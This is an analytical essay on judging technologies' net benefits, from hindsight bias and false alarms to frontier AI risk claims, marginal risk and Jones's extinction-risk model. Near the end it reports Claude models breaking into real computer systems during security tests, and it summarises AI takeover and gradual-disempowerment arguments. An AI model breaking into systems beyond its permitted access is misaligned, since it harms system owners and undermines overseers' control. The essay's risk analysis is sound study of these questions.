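Good polls show both that most Americans support nuclear power and that most don't want it nearby. The recent trend is clearer than the level of support, because support rose on every question that Gallup and Pew repeated after 2020.

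Opinion about social media moved the other way. In 2010 the political scientist Larry Diamond called the internet and mobile phones "liberation technology", though he also described how governments were learning to censor them. Wael Ghonim, whose Facebook page helped start the Egyptian protests of 2011, said that year that a society needed only the internet to free itself. In 2015 he said he had been wrong. The Economist's *Pessimism v progress* observed that by the start of the 2020s social media was better known for invading privacy and undermining democracy.

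The Economist attributes this kind of disappointment to a mixture of unrealised hopes and unforeseen consequences. Only the consequences count towards net benefit. If people expected a gain of 100 from a technology and got 20, they may be disappointed, but they are still 20 better off than without it.

### Why the past looks predictable

Anyone who studies an old technology already knows how it turned out, and this makes the result seem more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Knowing the result also distorts how people rate the decisions that led to it, a separate effect called outcome bias.

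In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short description of a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the description. He also told four other groups how the war had ended, giving each group a different ending. All five groups then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the description.

| Ending | Estimate by students who did not know the ending | Estimate by students told that this ending happened |
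|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurka victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four stories. Students who had heard the reported ending always rated it as more likely than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. The description mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students told of a British victory rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 out of 7 on average, while those told of a Gurka victory rated it at 4.1. In a later experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

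*Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of repeated experiments, lists one successful replication of hindsight bias, with 890 participants, and two failures. But *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that researchers have found the bias in many other settings, including medical diagnosis and patent disputes. The bias is probably real, though the two failures suggest that a small study may not detect it. Warning people about the bias does not noticeably reduce it, but helping them reconstruct what people thought at the time might.

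Hindsight bias makes old warnings about technology look hard to miss. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896, the first credible warning about asbestos to 1898, and the one about CFCs to 1974. We now know that all three warnings were right, but people at the time also heard warnings that were wrong.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 new products are harmful. Critics warn about 80 of the harmful products and 270 of the harmless ones, so the authorities receive 350 warnings, fewer than one in four of which are right. A historian who studies only the harmful products will find that critics warned about 80% of them, and may conclude that the authorities were negligent. To judge what the authorities could have foreseen, the historian would also have to read the 270 false warnings.

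### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described another reason societies act late. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

CFCs fit this description well. In 1930 a few chemists could have chosen a different gas, but they had no reason to. By 1985 scientists knew about the damage, but CFCs were in refrigerators, cars and factories around the world. Leaded petrol fits less well, because doctors were already warning about it in the 1920s.

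Switching early isn't always worthwhile, because most new products turn out to be reasonably safe. Suppose an industry can switch to a substitute for $10 million now or $1 billion in 25 years, when everyone will know whether its product is harmful. If the chance of harm is 10%, the expected cost of switching later is $100 million, so it is cheaper to switch now. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected cost of waiting is only $5 million, plus the expected harm in the meantime. But at the start, nobody may be able to tell a 10% chance from a 0.5% chance.

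Collingridge therefore recommended choices that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. One way is to keep working on substitutes before anyone is sure they are needed. DuPont did the opposite when it stopped looking for replacements for CFCs around 1980. Choosing small, short-lived products also helps. A company can change what goes into its spray cans within months, while a country that gives up nuclear power has to replace power stations built to run for decades.

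### Do verdicts drift only towards harm?

The verdicts on leaded fuel, CFCs and social media all became less favourable, and there are reasons to expect the same for other technologies. Harms such as cancer can take decades to appear. *Late lessons from early warnings: towards precaution and realism in research and policy*, a paper on the same theme as the agency's report, gives two reasons why regulators miss real harms more often than they raise false alarms. Research methods in the health and environmental sciences are biased towards missing harms, and short-term economic and political interests dominate decisions.

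But benefits can also appear late. Pressurised asthma inhalers arrived about 25 years after CFCs did, and economists' estimates of the American railways' value have risen since Fogel's. Technologies also become safer. American deaths in car accidents fell from around 240 per billion miles in the 1920s to around 12, according to The Economist. Nuclear power has also regained support.

The European Environment Agency's first volume covered 14 hazards, and in every case the authorities had failed to act on an early warning. Its editors had invited industry representatives to submit cases of the opposite mistake, in which governments took precautions against a danger that wasn't real, but received no suitable examples. Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume. They collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had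 called false alarms and checked each against reviews by scientific bodies.

To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. A regulator must have acted against the suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. The chapter's list of cases breaks down as follows:

| Classification | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
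| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer, acid rain |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | Vaccines and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power, Three Mile Island |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, a maize disease |

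The swine flu case shows the harm a false alarm can do. In 1976 twelve soldiers at an American base fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country against an epidemic that never came. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme because some recipients had developed a rare nerve disease. By mid-December there were reports of 107 cases of the disease, including six deaths.

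Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precautions. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) had already criticised an earlier version of the count, which Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) published in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox objected that its criteria could label a risk as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of causation.

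This criticism seems fair. The list of real risks includes monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that food regulators generally consider safe in normal amounts. The definition also makes false alarms hard to find. Scientists can rarely prove that something is harmless, so a mistaken alarm may stay among the disputed cases indefinitely. The alarm about vaccines and autism was false and led some parents not to vaccinate their children, yet it doesn't count because no regulator acted on it. On the other hand, Hansen and Tickner took their cases from critics who were trying to find false alarms, and so many of these cases involved real or disputed risks that there is good reason to distrust the critics' lists.

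In *The Global Warming Alarm*, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong reached the opposite result. They looked at 26 past alarms about environmental catastrophe that experts, politicians and the media had endorsed, and judged none of the forecasts accurate. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman checked the two cases he knew about. One was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. Green and Armstrong had coded the forecast of harm as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon saves lives. Hansen and Tickner list radon as a real risk.

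Neither count shows how often alarms are false, since the researchers chose cases that other people had already singled out. A better test would follow every product flagged in a dated source, such as all those a medical journal warned about in 1960. On present evidence, late discoveries of harm seem more common than late discoveries of safety, partly because people rarely go back and study a product that caused no trouble. That doesn't justify assuming that the verdict on a particular technology will get worse.

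### Expecting to change your mind

If someone did have good reason to expect a worse verdict later, they should already have lowered their opinion. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that social media will have done more good than harm up to 2030. A large study is due next year. Good news from it would raise the forecaster's probability to 80%, and bad news would lower it to 40%. Probability theory requires that:

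Probability now = (chance of good news × probability after it) + (chance of bad news × probability after it)

If good and bad news are equally likely, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%, so the forecaster is consistent. But if the forecaster thinks bad news has a 75% chance, the right-hand side is 50%, and today's forecast should be 50% too.

The formula fixes only the average of the possible changes, so one direction can be much more likely than the other. Suppose someone is 80% confident that a new type of reactor is worth having, and thinks there is a 1% chance of a serious accident next year, which would cut their confidence to 30%. To balance this, a year without an accident should raise it to about 80.5%. Their confidence will almost certainly rise slightly over the year, but the expected change is zero.

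We can test forecasters against this rule. If their probabilities fell by an average of 15 points across hundreds of technologies, they were probably too optimistic at the start and should begin with lower probabilities next time. We must choose the technologies before anyone knows how they turned out, which rules out the four in this section's table.

The rule applies only when one judge is answering one fixed question. A power station's net benefit up to 2020 and its net benefit up to 2100 are different quantities, and the second could be predictably lower if the plant has closed and people are still paying to guard its waste.

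Public opinion can also shift predictably as the population changes. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 50% of adults under 35 favoured building a nuclear plant in their area, compared with 39% of those aged 55 and over. If everyone keeps their present view, support will rise as younger people replace older ones, even without new evidence about reactors.

### Settling a question about 2050

In 2018 Elon University and the Pew Research Center asked experts what historians would think fifty years later about the internet's effect on people's lives. The replies, in Elon University's *Full Responses*, differ widely. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet, expected the verdict to be "net positive". Paul Vixie, another internet pioneer, wrote that it had brought in an era of "popular delusions and the madness of crowds".

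Nobody will be able to score these answers in 2069, because the question doesn't specify which historians count or what happens if they disagree. "Will social media be judged net beneficial in 2050?" also lacks a rule for deciding the answer, and a forecast needs one.

The simplest rule uses fixed measurements, such as the rate of depression among teenagers in a named survey. Anyone can check the result, but a measurement alone doesn't show what the technology caused. Fixed measurements also leave out effects nobody has thought of yet. A rule for CFCs written in 1930 would probably have counted poisonings and fires in kitchens, and CFCs would have passed easily despite the damage they did to the ozone layer.

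A named panel could take new discoveries into account. The question might be whether most of thirty economists, historians and doctors, chosen by a national academy, will vote that social media has done more good than harm. But panel members have hindsight bias and political opinions, and forecasters would have an incentive to predict the panel's prejudices instead of the technology's effects. The institution responsible for the verdict might also close before it is due. A question written in 1975 for the Office of Technology Assessment to settle in 2000 would have had no judge, because Congress stopped funding the office in 1995.

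The third option is to write down the method in advance and let future analysts supply the data. This protocol would state the baseline, the people and years to include, the value of a statistical life and the discount rate. It could also require analysts to include any effect that a scientific review has established by then. This leaves less room for prejudice, but the analysts would still have to make many judgements, particularly about the baseline. A method that looks sensible today may also look foolish in 2050. For example, American guidance on discount rates changed direction twice within a few years.

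A protocol with a panel to fill its gaps is probably the best of these for a broad question. The forecast should also state whether the panel will use today's values or those of 2050, because someone may be confident about social media's effects on teenagers but have no idea how much people in 2050 will care about privacy.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a system of government that separates values from facts in this way, under the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Voters would elect representatives to define a measure of national welfare, which officials would calculate after the fact. Traders would then bet on how high welfare would be if the government adopted a proposed policy, and how high if it did not. If the market prices clearly implied higher welfare with the policy, it would become law.

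Suppose a government is considering a law to keep children under 16 off social media. Traders can buy two contracts, both of which pay out according to the country's welfare score in 2050. The exchange cancels trades in the first if the law fails, and trades in the second if it passes. If the first trades at 62 and the second at 58, traders on average expect a higher score with the law, and the government adopts it. People who know something useful can profit by correcting the prices, whereas an expert on a panel may lose nothing by being wrong.

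The prices can mislead, however, if the government tends to pass such a law only when things are already going badly. Suppose the law would help in either of two situations:

| | Welfare with the law | Welfare without it |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers are in crisis | 45 | 40 |
| Teenagers are doing well | 72 | 70 |

If traders expect the law to pass only in a crisis, the contract for passing it will trade at 45 and the contract for not passing it at 70. The law will look very harmful, even though it would raise welfare with or without a crisis. Deciding some cases at random would remove this distortion, but few legislators would agree to it. Traders would also have to tie up their money until 2050, so the market might attract few of them.

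Once people have adopted a technology, the voting half of the proposal is easier to use than the betting half. Citizens could decide how much weight to give a year of life, a lost IQ point or an hour with friends. Forecasters could then predict what a future study will report about each effect, and anyone who disagreed with the weights could change them without a new forecast.

Betting on the technology's net benefit is harder because nobody can measure welfare in the world without it, so the exchange could pay out only on an estimate. A trader who bets that CFCs did more harm than good before 1974 is betting on what the assessors will conclude, which depends partly on which refrigerators they think people would have bought instead.

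## What the methods offer for claims about frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Some of their developers already publish something close to a verdict. Since February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has required itself to explain every few months whether it thinks its models' benefits justify their risks. In its first Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test", but it gave no figure for the benefits or the harms.

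### What the claims are about

Public claims about AI's benefits and risks often concern different things. Some are about a single model; Microsoft, for instance, considers how much a new model adds to the tools people can already get, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Anthropic's conclusion is about a company. Governments and critics tend to judge the whole technology, or a future version of it. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) said winning the AI race would bring "a new golden age of human flourishing". The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), organised by the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses humans until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

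| What is judged | Example | Baseline it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One model's release | Microsoft's test of what a model adds | The developer withholds the model, and all the others stay available |
| One company | Anthropic's cost-benefit conclusion | An AI industry without the company, whose staff and customers go to rivals |
| The whole technology | The White House's "golden age" | No frontier AI, or frontier AI that arrives later or under stricter rules |

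A favourable answer in one row is only weak evidence for a favourable answer in another. For example, releasing one more chatbot when many already exist may do slightly more good than harm, even if the world would be better off with no chatbots at all.

Some documents mention benefits and risks without weighing them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* notes that AI's skill in biology can lead to cures and can also make biological weapons easier to build. Both points are true, but they don't establish whether the good outweighs the harm.

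Anthropic's conclusion does have a baseline, since the company counts only the benefits it provides beyond those of the industry as a whole, such as safety techniques that rivals adopt, advice to governments and discounts for charities. It treats separately the possible harm that its progress may help other developers build powerful models sooner. They can copy its methods, train their own models on Claude's answers, or raise money more easily because Anthropic has shown that AI sells. Anthropic calls this a meaningful caveat to its finding that risks are low, and says it isn't obvious whether faster development is good or bad overall. But if the baseline is a world without Anthropic, the effect on rivals could be the largest item in the sum, so leaving it as a caveat makes the conclusion much weaker than it sounds.

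In August 2026 the company raised its rating of the danger from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It still concluded that its work passed the test. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objected that a company obviously can't be objective about this. That is a reason to check the conclusion rather than reject it, but without numbers outsiders can't tell how much more risk would change it.

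### Would others have built it anyway?

Developers often argue that if they stopped, someone less careful would carry on. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 version dropped that approach. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

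The argument is reasonable in form. Economic historians make the same point about James Watt, since mine owners without his engine would still have had older ones. But the argument has consequences that developers mention less often.

Asking what would have happened without a developer reduces its credit as well as its blame. A developer that excuses a harm because rivals six months behind would have caused it anyway can't also take full credit for the cures.

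Even a six-month head start may have lasting effects, and Anthropic lists both harms and benefits. Faster progress leaves less time to study models before they become dangerous and for governments to write rules. But it may also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, and advanced AI might be safer if it arrives before computer chips become extremely plentiful. None of these effects is quantified, and the net effect could be good or bad.

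The argument has a further difficulty when every developer makes it. Suppose five companies could each train the same dangerous model, and there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if at least one of them does. Each can truthfully say that if it withdrew, the risk would still be 10%, so its contribution is zero. The five contributions then add up to zero, even though the companies together create the whole 10% risk. Social media users face a similar trap, since one person gains nothing by leaving if everyone else stays.

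So the argument may excuse a single company but not the industry, because governments, or the companies acting together, could choose to have all five stop. Only they could make that choice. Anthropic accepts part of this. It says in its policy that it will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match.

Whether rivals would have caught up anyway can partly be checked. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than its best public model. If competitors release something similar within a few months, that will support the argument that they would have caught up, though less so if they learned from Anthropic's earlier models. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI paused its training runs for two weeks in 2026 after a security failure and did not lose the race to China. That pause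 was too short to show how a longer one would affect the race.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a technology or release adds beyond what people could already do without it:

Marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it

To estimate the second term, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a scenario such as a cyberattack into steps and uses historical frequencies, case studies and expert advice to estimate how likely each step would be without AI. This works for crimes that people already commit, but not in the same way for loss of control over an AI system, which can't happen in a world without AI.

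The idea is especially useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds little risk if it only provides what people can already get cheaply and easily, and that open models stronger than the best closed ones need the most testing. It also warns that a comparison on release day does not show how much harm the model could do later. Users can modify a downloaded model, and the developer can't take it back.

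The main weakness is that the baseline moves. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers compare their models with different baselines, including competitors' models. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe starts at 0.1%, and each new model raises it by a tenth compared with the models already on sale. Every developer can report that its release made little difference, but after twenty releases the yearly risk is 0.67%, nearly seven times the starting level.

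Developers can also use a competitor's carelessness as an excuse for lowering their own standards. Under its framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a provision that drew criticism when Fortune (2025) reported it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly criticizes Microsoft for basing its assessment of risk partly on how much risk other companies tolerate.

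The remedy is to report total risk as well as marginal risk. In its February report, Anthropic did this for the danger that its models would help someone make new kinds of biological weapon. It rated as low both the marginal risk, compared with other developers' systems, and the total risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. Its policy now requires its board and an oversight trust to approve any decision to go ahead that depends heavily on marginal risk.

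### A trial with 153 novices

The best public measurement of marginal risk so far is a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

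| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but the AI group got further on average, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

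The trial is good evidence against AI having a very large effect on beginners, but weak evidence against a modest one. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few finished, a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time.

AI makes far more difference in computer-based tasks than in lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. Pipetting and keeping cells alive take skills that are hard to learn from text, so a test on a computer can overstate what someone could do in a lab.

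Results like these quickly become outdated. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and participants got GPT-5 only in August 2025. Developers had released stronger models by the time the paper came out in February 2026. Users are also getting better at asking for help, and companies are building AI into laboratory tools. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The result supports a verdict only about beginners using models from mid-2025.

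The choice of comparison also limits the study, because the control group had no AI at all. That suits judging what chatbots in general have added, but to judge one new release, researchers would have to compare people using it with people using last year's models. Repeating the same tasks every year with both groups would show how the risk is changing, and larger groups would make a modest effect easier to see.

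### Measuring the benefits

Most people use chatbots for free or for a flat fee, so sales figures leave out much of the chatbots' value. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the *Wall Street Journal* that generative AI gave Americans a consumer surplus of $97 billion in 2024. Their survey found that the average user would want $98 to give it up for a month, and they multiplied this by 82 million users and twelve months.

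The estimate shares the weaknesses of the early figures for Facebook. Each user imagined giving up AI alone, while everyone else kept it. A job applicant might pay a lot for help with a cover letter when rivals have the same help, but employers would learn just as much about the applicants if none of them used AI. The figure also leaves out people who don't use AI but lose work to it or have to read what it produces. It probably understates how much money users would now want in return for giving up AI, because the models have improved and more people rely on them.

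Surveys may not measure value well. *LifeVal* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI help with everyday activities and compared the answers with household spending, wages in related jobs and how people feel during each activity. These measures accounted for only about 40% of the variation in the answers. *LifeVal* takes this as a sign that willingness to pay captures something the other measures miss. It could also mean that people find it hard to price a service they have barely tried.

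Cheaper output can even make people worse off. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) presents a theoretical model that treats AI-written content as pollution that makes good work harder to find. If readers are sensitive enough to the clutter, total welfare falls as AI gets cheaper, even though prices fall too. The model doesn't establish that readers are that sensitive, but it shows why falling prices are poor evidence of a benefit when a product affects people who don't buy it.

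Trials avoid some of these problems by measuring what people learn or produce. Three trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 gave very different answers:

| Trial | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* | Eight weeks of teacher-led use | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away* | 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Small gains, similar to those from the same website without an AI tutor |
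| Liu and colleagues, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* | 30 instructors at an American university | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

The first result would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and the last would move a student down to about the 36th. All three results could be right, because the trials took place in different circumstances. In Sierra Leone a teacher led the sessions, and pupils probably had few other sources of individual help. Pupils in Tennessee already had Khan Academy's lessons and seldom used the tutor. Railways were similarly worth more in countries without canals. At the university, students may have let the AI do work they would have learned from. But this explanation is only a guess, since the trials also differ in the software, the students' ages and what they measured. Google was also testing its own product.

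None of the trials lasted long enough to show whether the pupils will earn more. To convert test scores into wages, an analyst would multiply uncertain estimates together, as researchers did with lead and IQ. The gains in Sierra Leone went mostly to stronger pupils, so the total would also depend on whose progress the analyst gives more weight to.

### How much risk would the benefits justify?

The largest feared harm is a catastrophe that has not happened. The break-even test used for nuclear power gives the probability at which such a disaster would cancel the benefits. An AI that prevented one million deaths a year would save 20 million lives over twenty years. About 60 million people die each year, so an AI that prevented a sixth of those deaths would save 200 million lives over the same period. The American consumer surplus of $97 billion a year is equivalent to preventing about 6,800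 deaths a year, valued at $14.2 million each, or 137,000 over twenty years.

| Benefit over twenty years | Break-even for a disaster killing 100 million | Break-even for a disaster killing all 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 137,000 lives (consumer surplus at its 2024 level) | 0.14% | 0.0017% |
| 20 million lives | 20% | 0.25% |
| 200 million lives | Over 100% | 2.5% |

The benefits that economists have measured so far would justify accepting only a tiny chance of extinction. The case for accepting more risk depends on medical and economic gains that are mostly still to come, so both the gains and the risk are forecasts. The first row understates the worldwide surplus because it covers only American users, but even a surplus a hundred times larger would raise the last column to only 0.17%.

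Estimates of the risk fall on both sides of these thresholds. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of prediction) put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The superforecaster's figure is between the thresholds in the second and third rows, and the expert's is above both. The comparison is rough because the forecasts run to 2100 and the benefits should cover the same period.

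Two changes to the inputs would matter more than any refinement. Counting future generations among the victims lowers the threshold for acceptable risk. If 100 billion people would otherwise have lived, saving 20 million lives would justify a risk of only about 0.02%. If AI also made other catastrophes less likely, perhaps by speeding up vaccine development, that reduction should be subtracted from the risk AI poses before that risk is compared with the threshold.

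### Jones's model

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has worked out how much extinction risk faster growth might justify. In the simplest version in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year that people run it, and each year brings a 1% chance that it kills everyone. They should keep going until:

Value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly risk

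Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. With a yearly risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. Because 6 is below 10, people should start, then stop once they are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right-hand side is 5, which is already below 6, so they should never start.

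How long people should run the AI depends on *γ*, the equivalent of *μ* in Britain's discount rate. If *γ* is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. People should run the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and carries a 33% chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter. People should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

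A second version has a single gamble at the start. It gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting in return for permanently faster growth, and then adds the possibility that AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100:

| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
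| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because consuming more can improve life only up to a limit. Longer lives justify far more risk, because the extra years directly offset the chance of dying early.

In the model, giving later years more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on how AI affects the death rate. With infinite consumption and *γ* at 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Jones explains why with a simpler example in which the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles how long they live. This doubles the total years of life, so someone who just adds up those years would accept a 50% chance of losing everything.

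Jones offers the model to show what the answer depends on, not to give advice, and calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". Yet raising the risk from 1% to 2% changes the best choice in the model from 40 years of AI to none.

The baseline deserves as much scrutiny. The comparison world has no AI and a death rate that never falls. If ordinary medicine would have halved the death rate within fifty years, AI should get credit only for doing it sooner, and the 29% would shrink. The model also considers only two options, using AI or never using it. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait while researchers make AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a blog post that extends the model, examined such pauses. Its author later found an error in the code, and the corrected version shows that a pause is the best choice in some cases that the original missed.

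Some people would reject the calculation itself because it treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though only the first could end human history. Jones says this difference could justify more caution. The model also implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Yet poor people have little say in what AI companies do.

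A good outcome would not show that the gamble was wise, because only survivors could judge it. If people used AI for forty years at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, there would be a one-in-three chance that everyone would die. If they survived, they would be 55 times richer when they looked back on the decision.

### What to record now

Even a narrower verdict will need evidence that is easy to collect now and hard to reconstruct later, most urgently a comparison group. Facebook's arrival at one college after another let economists measure its effect, but AI companies usually release a model to everyone at once. They could instead choose at random which customers on a waiting list get it first, and let researchers compare the groups. Anthropic staggered one release in 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview early to organisations that would use it to secure their software. But Anthropic chose those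 organisations, so they probably differ from the ones that had to wait. People who don't use AI are also becoming harder to find. Hong and colleagues had to block it on their participants' devices and network.

To judge near misses, we need to know how often nothing went wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times during security tests, after a mistake in the set-up gave them access to the internet. Mowshowitz reports that the mistake affected 141,006 test runs, so the rate was about one break-in in 47,000. Without the total number of runs, nobody could calculate a rate to compare with a later model's. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had deliberately switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, where the safeguards are on.

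The first break-in went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter from members of Congress published by Rep. Casar's office. The members also complained that Anthropic had withheld information they had requested. If companies find incidents mainly when a competitor's disclosure prompts them to look, a year with no reported incidents may mean only that nobody checked.

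Public databases help, but an analyst would need to separate warnings about risk from events in which something went wrong. For example, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), concerns a company's published warning about risk.

Analysts will also need the standards that developers set beforehand. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, the last of which revised its threshold for new biological weapons. Mowshowitz thinks the revised threshold focuses too narrowly on whether AI can replace scarce experts. A company can have good reasons to change its own test, but it can also change it when a model is about to fail. Anthropic keeps the old versions online with the changes marked, so a later analyst can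 apply the original threshold and see whether the result would have been different.

Outside reviewers need enough access to challenge a developer's claims. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that covers AI automating research. It published both its review of the original text and an updated review that anticipated the company's corrections, so readers can see what changed. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report both covers a model capable of automating AI research and leaves out important information. Its oversight trust can request one at other times, but had not done so for the August report. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to use outside evaluators and disclose incidents, so that companies would no longer decide whether to do so.

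Defining a bad result in writing now would also help. A government could commission a protocol for judging AI's effects up to 2035 and deposit the data with an independent archive. The longer it waits, the more the effects already visible will influence the choice of method.

### How far the analogy holds

All of this assumes that people will still be able to look back and correct their mistakes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think people will. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. An invention may come quickly, but firms take decades to reorganise around it, which gives people time to notice harms and respond. If they are right, the methods used for railways and social media should work for AI, with the usual delays.

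Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long worked on the dangers of AI, argue the opposite in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect an AI much more capable than humans to pursue goals nobody intended and kill everyone, leaving no chance to try again. If they are right, even a favourable retrospective verdict on earlier models would be no guide to the danger from this one. Collingridge's advice to choose technologies that are easy to correct would apply before anyone built such an AI.

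The record so far doesn't show which view is right. The harmful incidents of 2026 were small enough to investigate and fix, which fits the first view. It also fits the second, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect failures to be correctable until AI becomes too capable to stop. Better evidence would come from tracking whether developers find problems faster as models improve. Three months is a long time for a break-in to go unnoticed when new models arrive every few months.

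People could also lose control gradually. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how companies and governments might depend less on human workers and voters over time, and so have less reason to serve them. Each step could pass a cost-benefit test at the time, but people might eventually be unable to reverse the process even if most regretted it.

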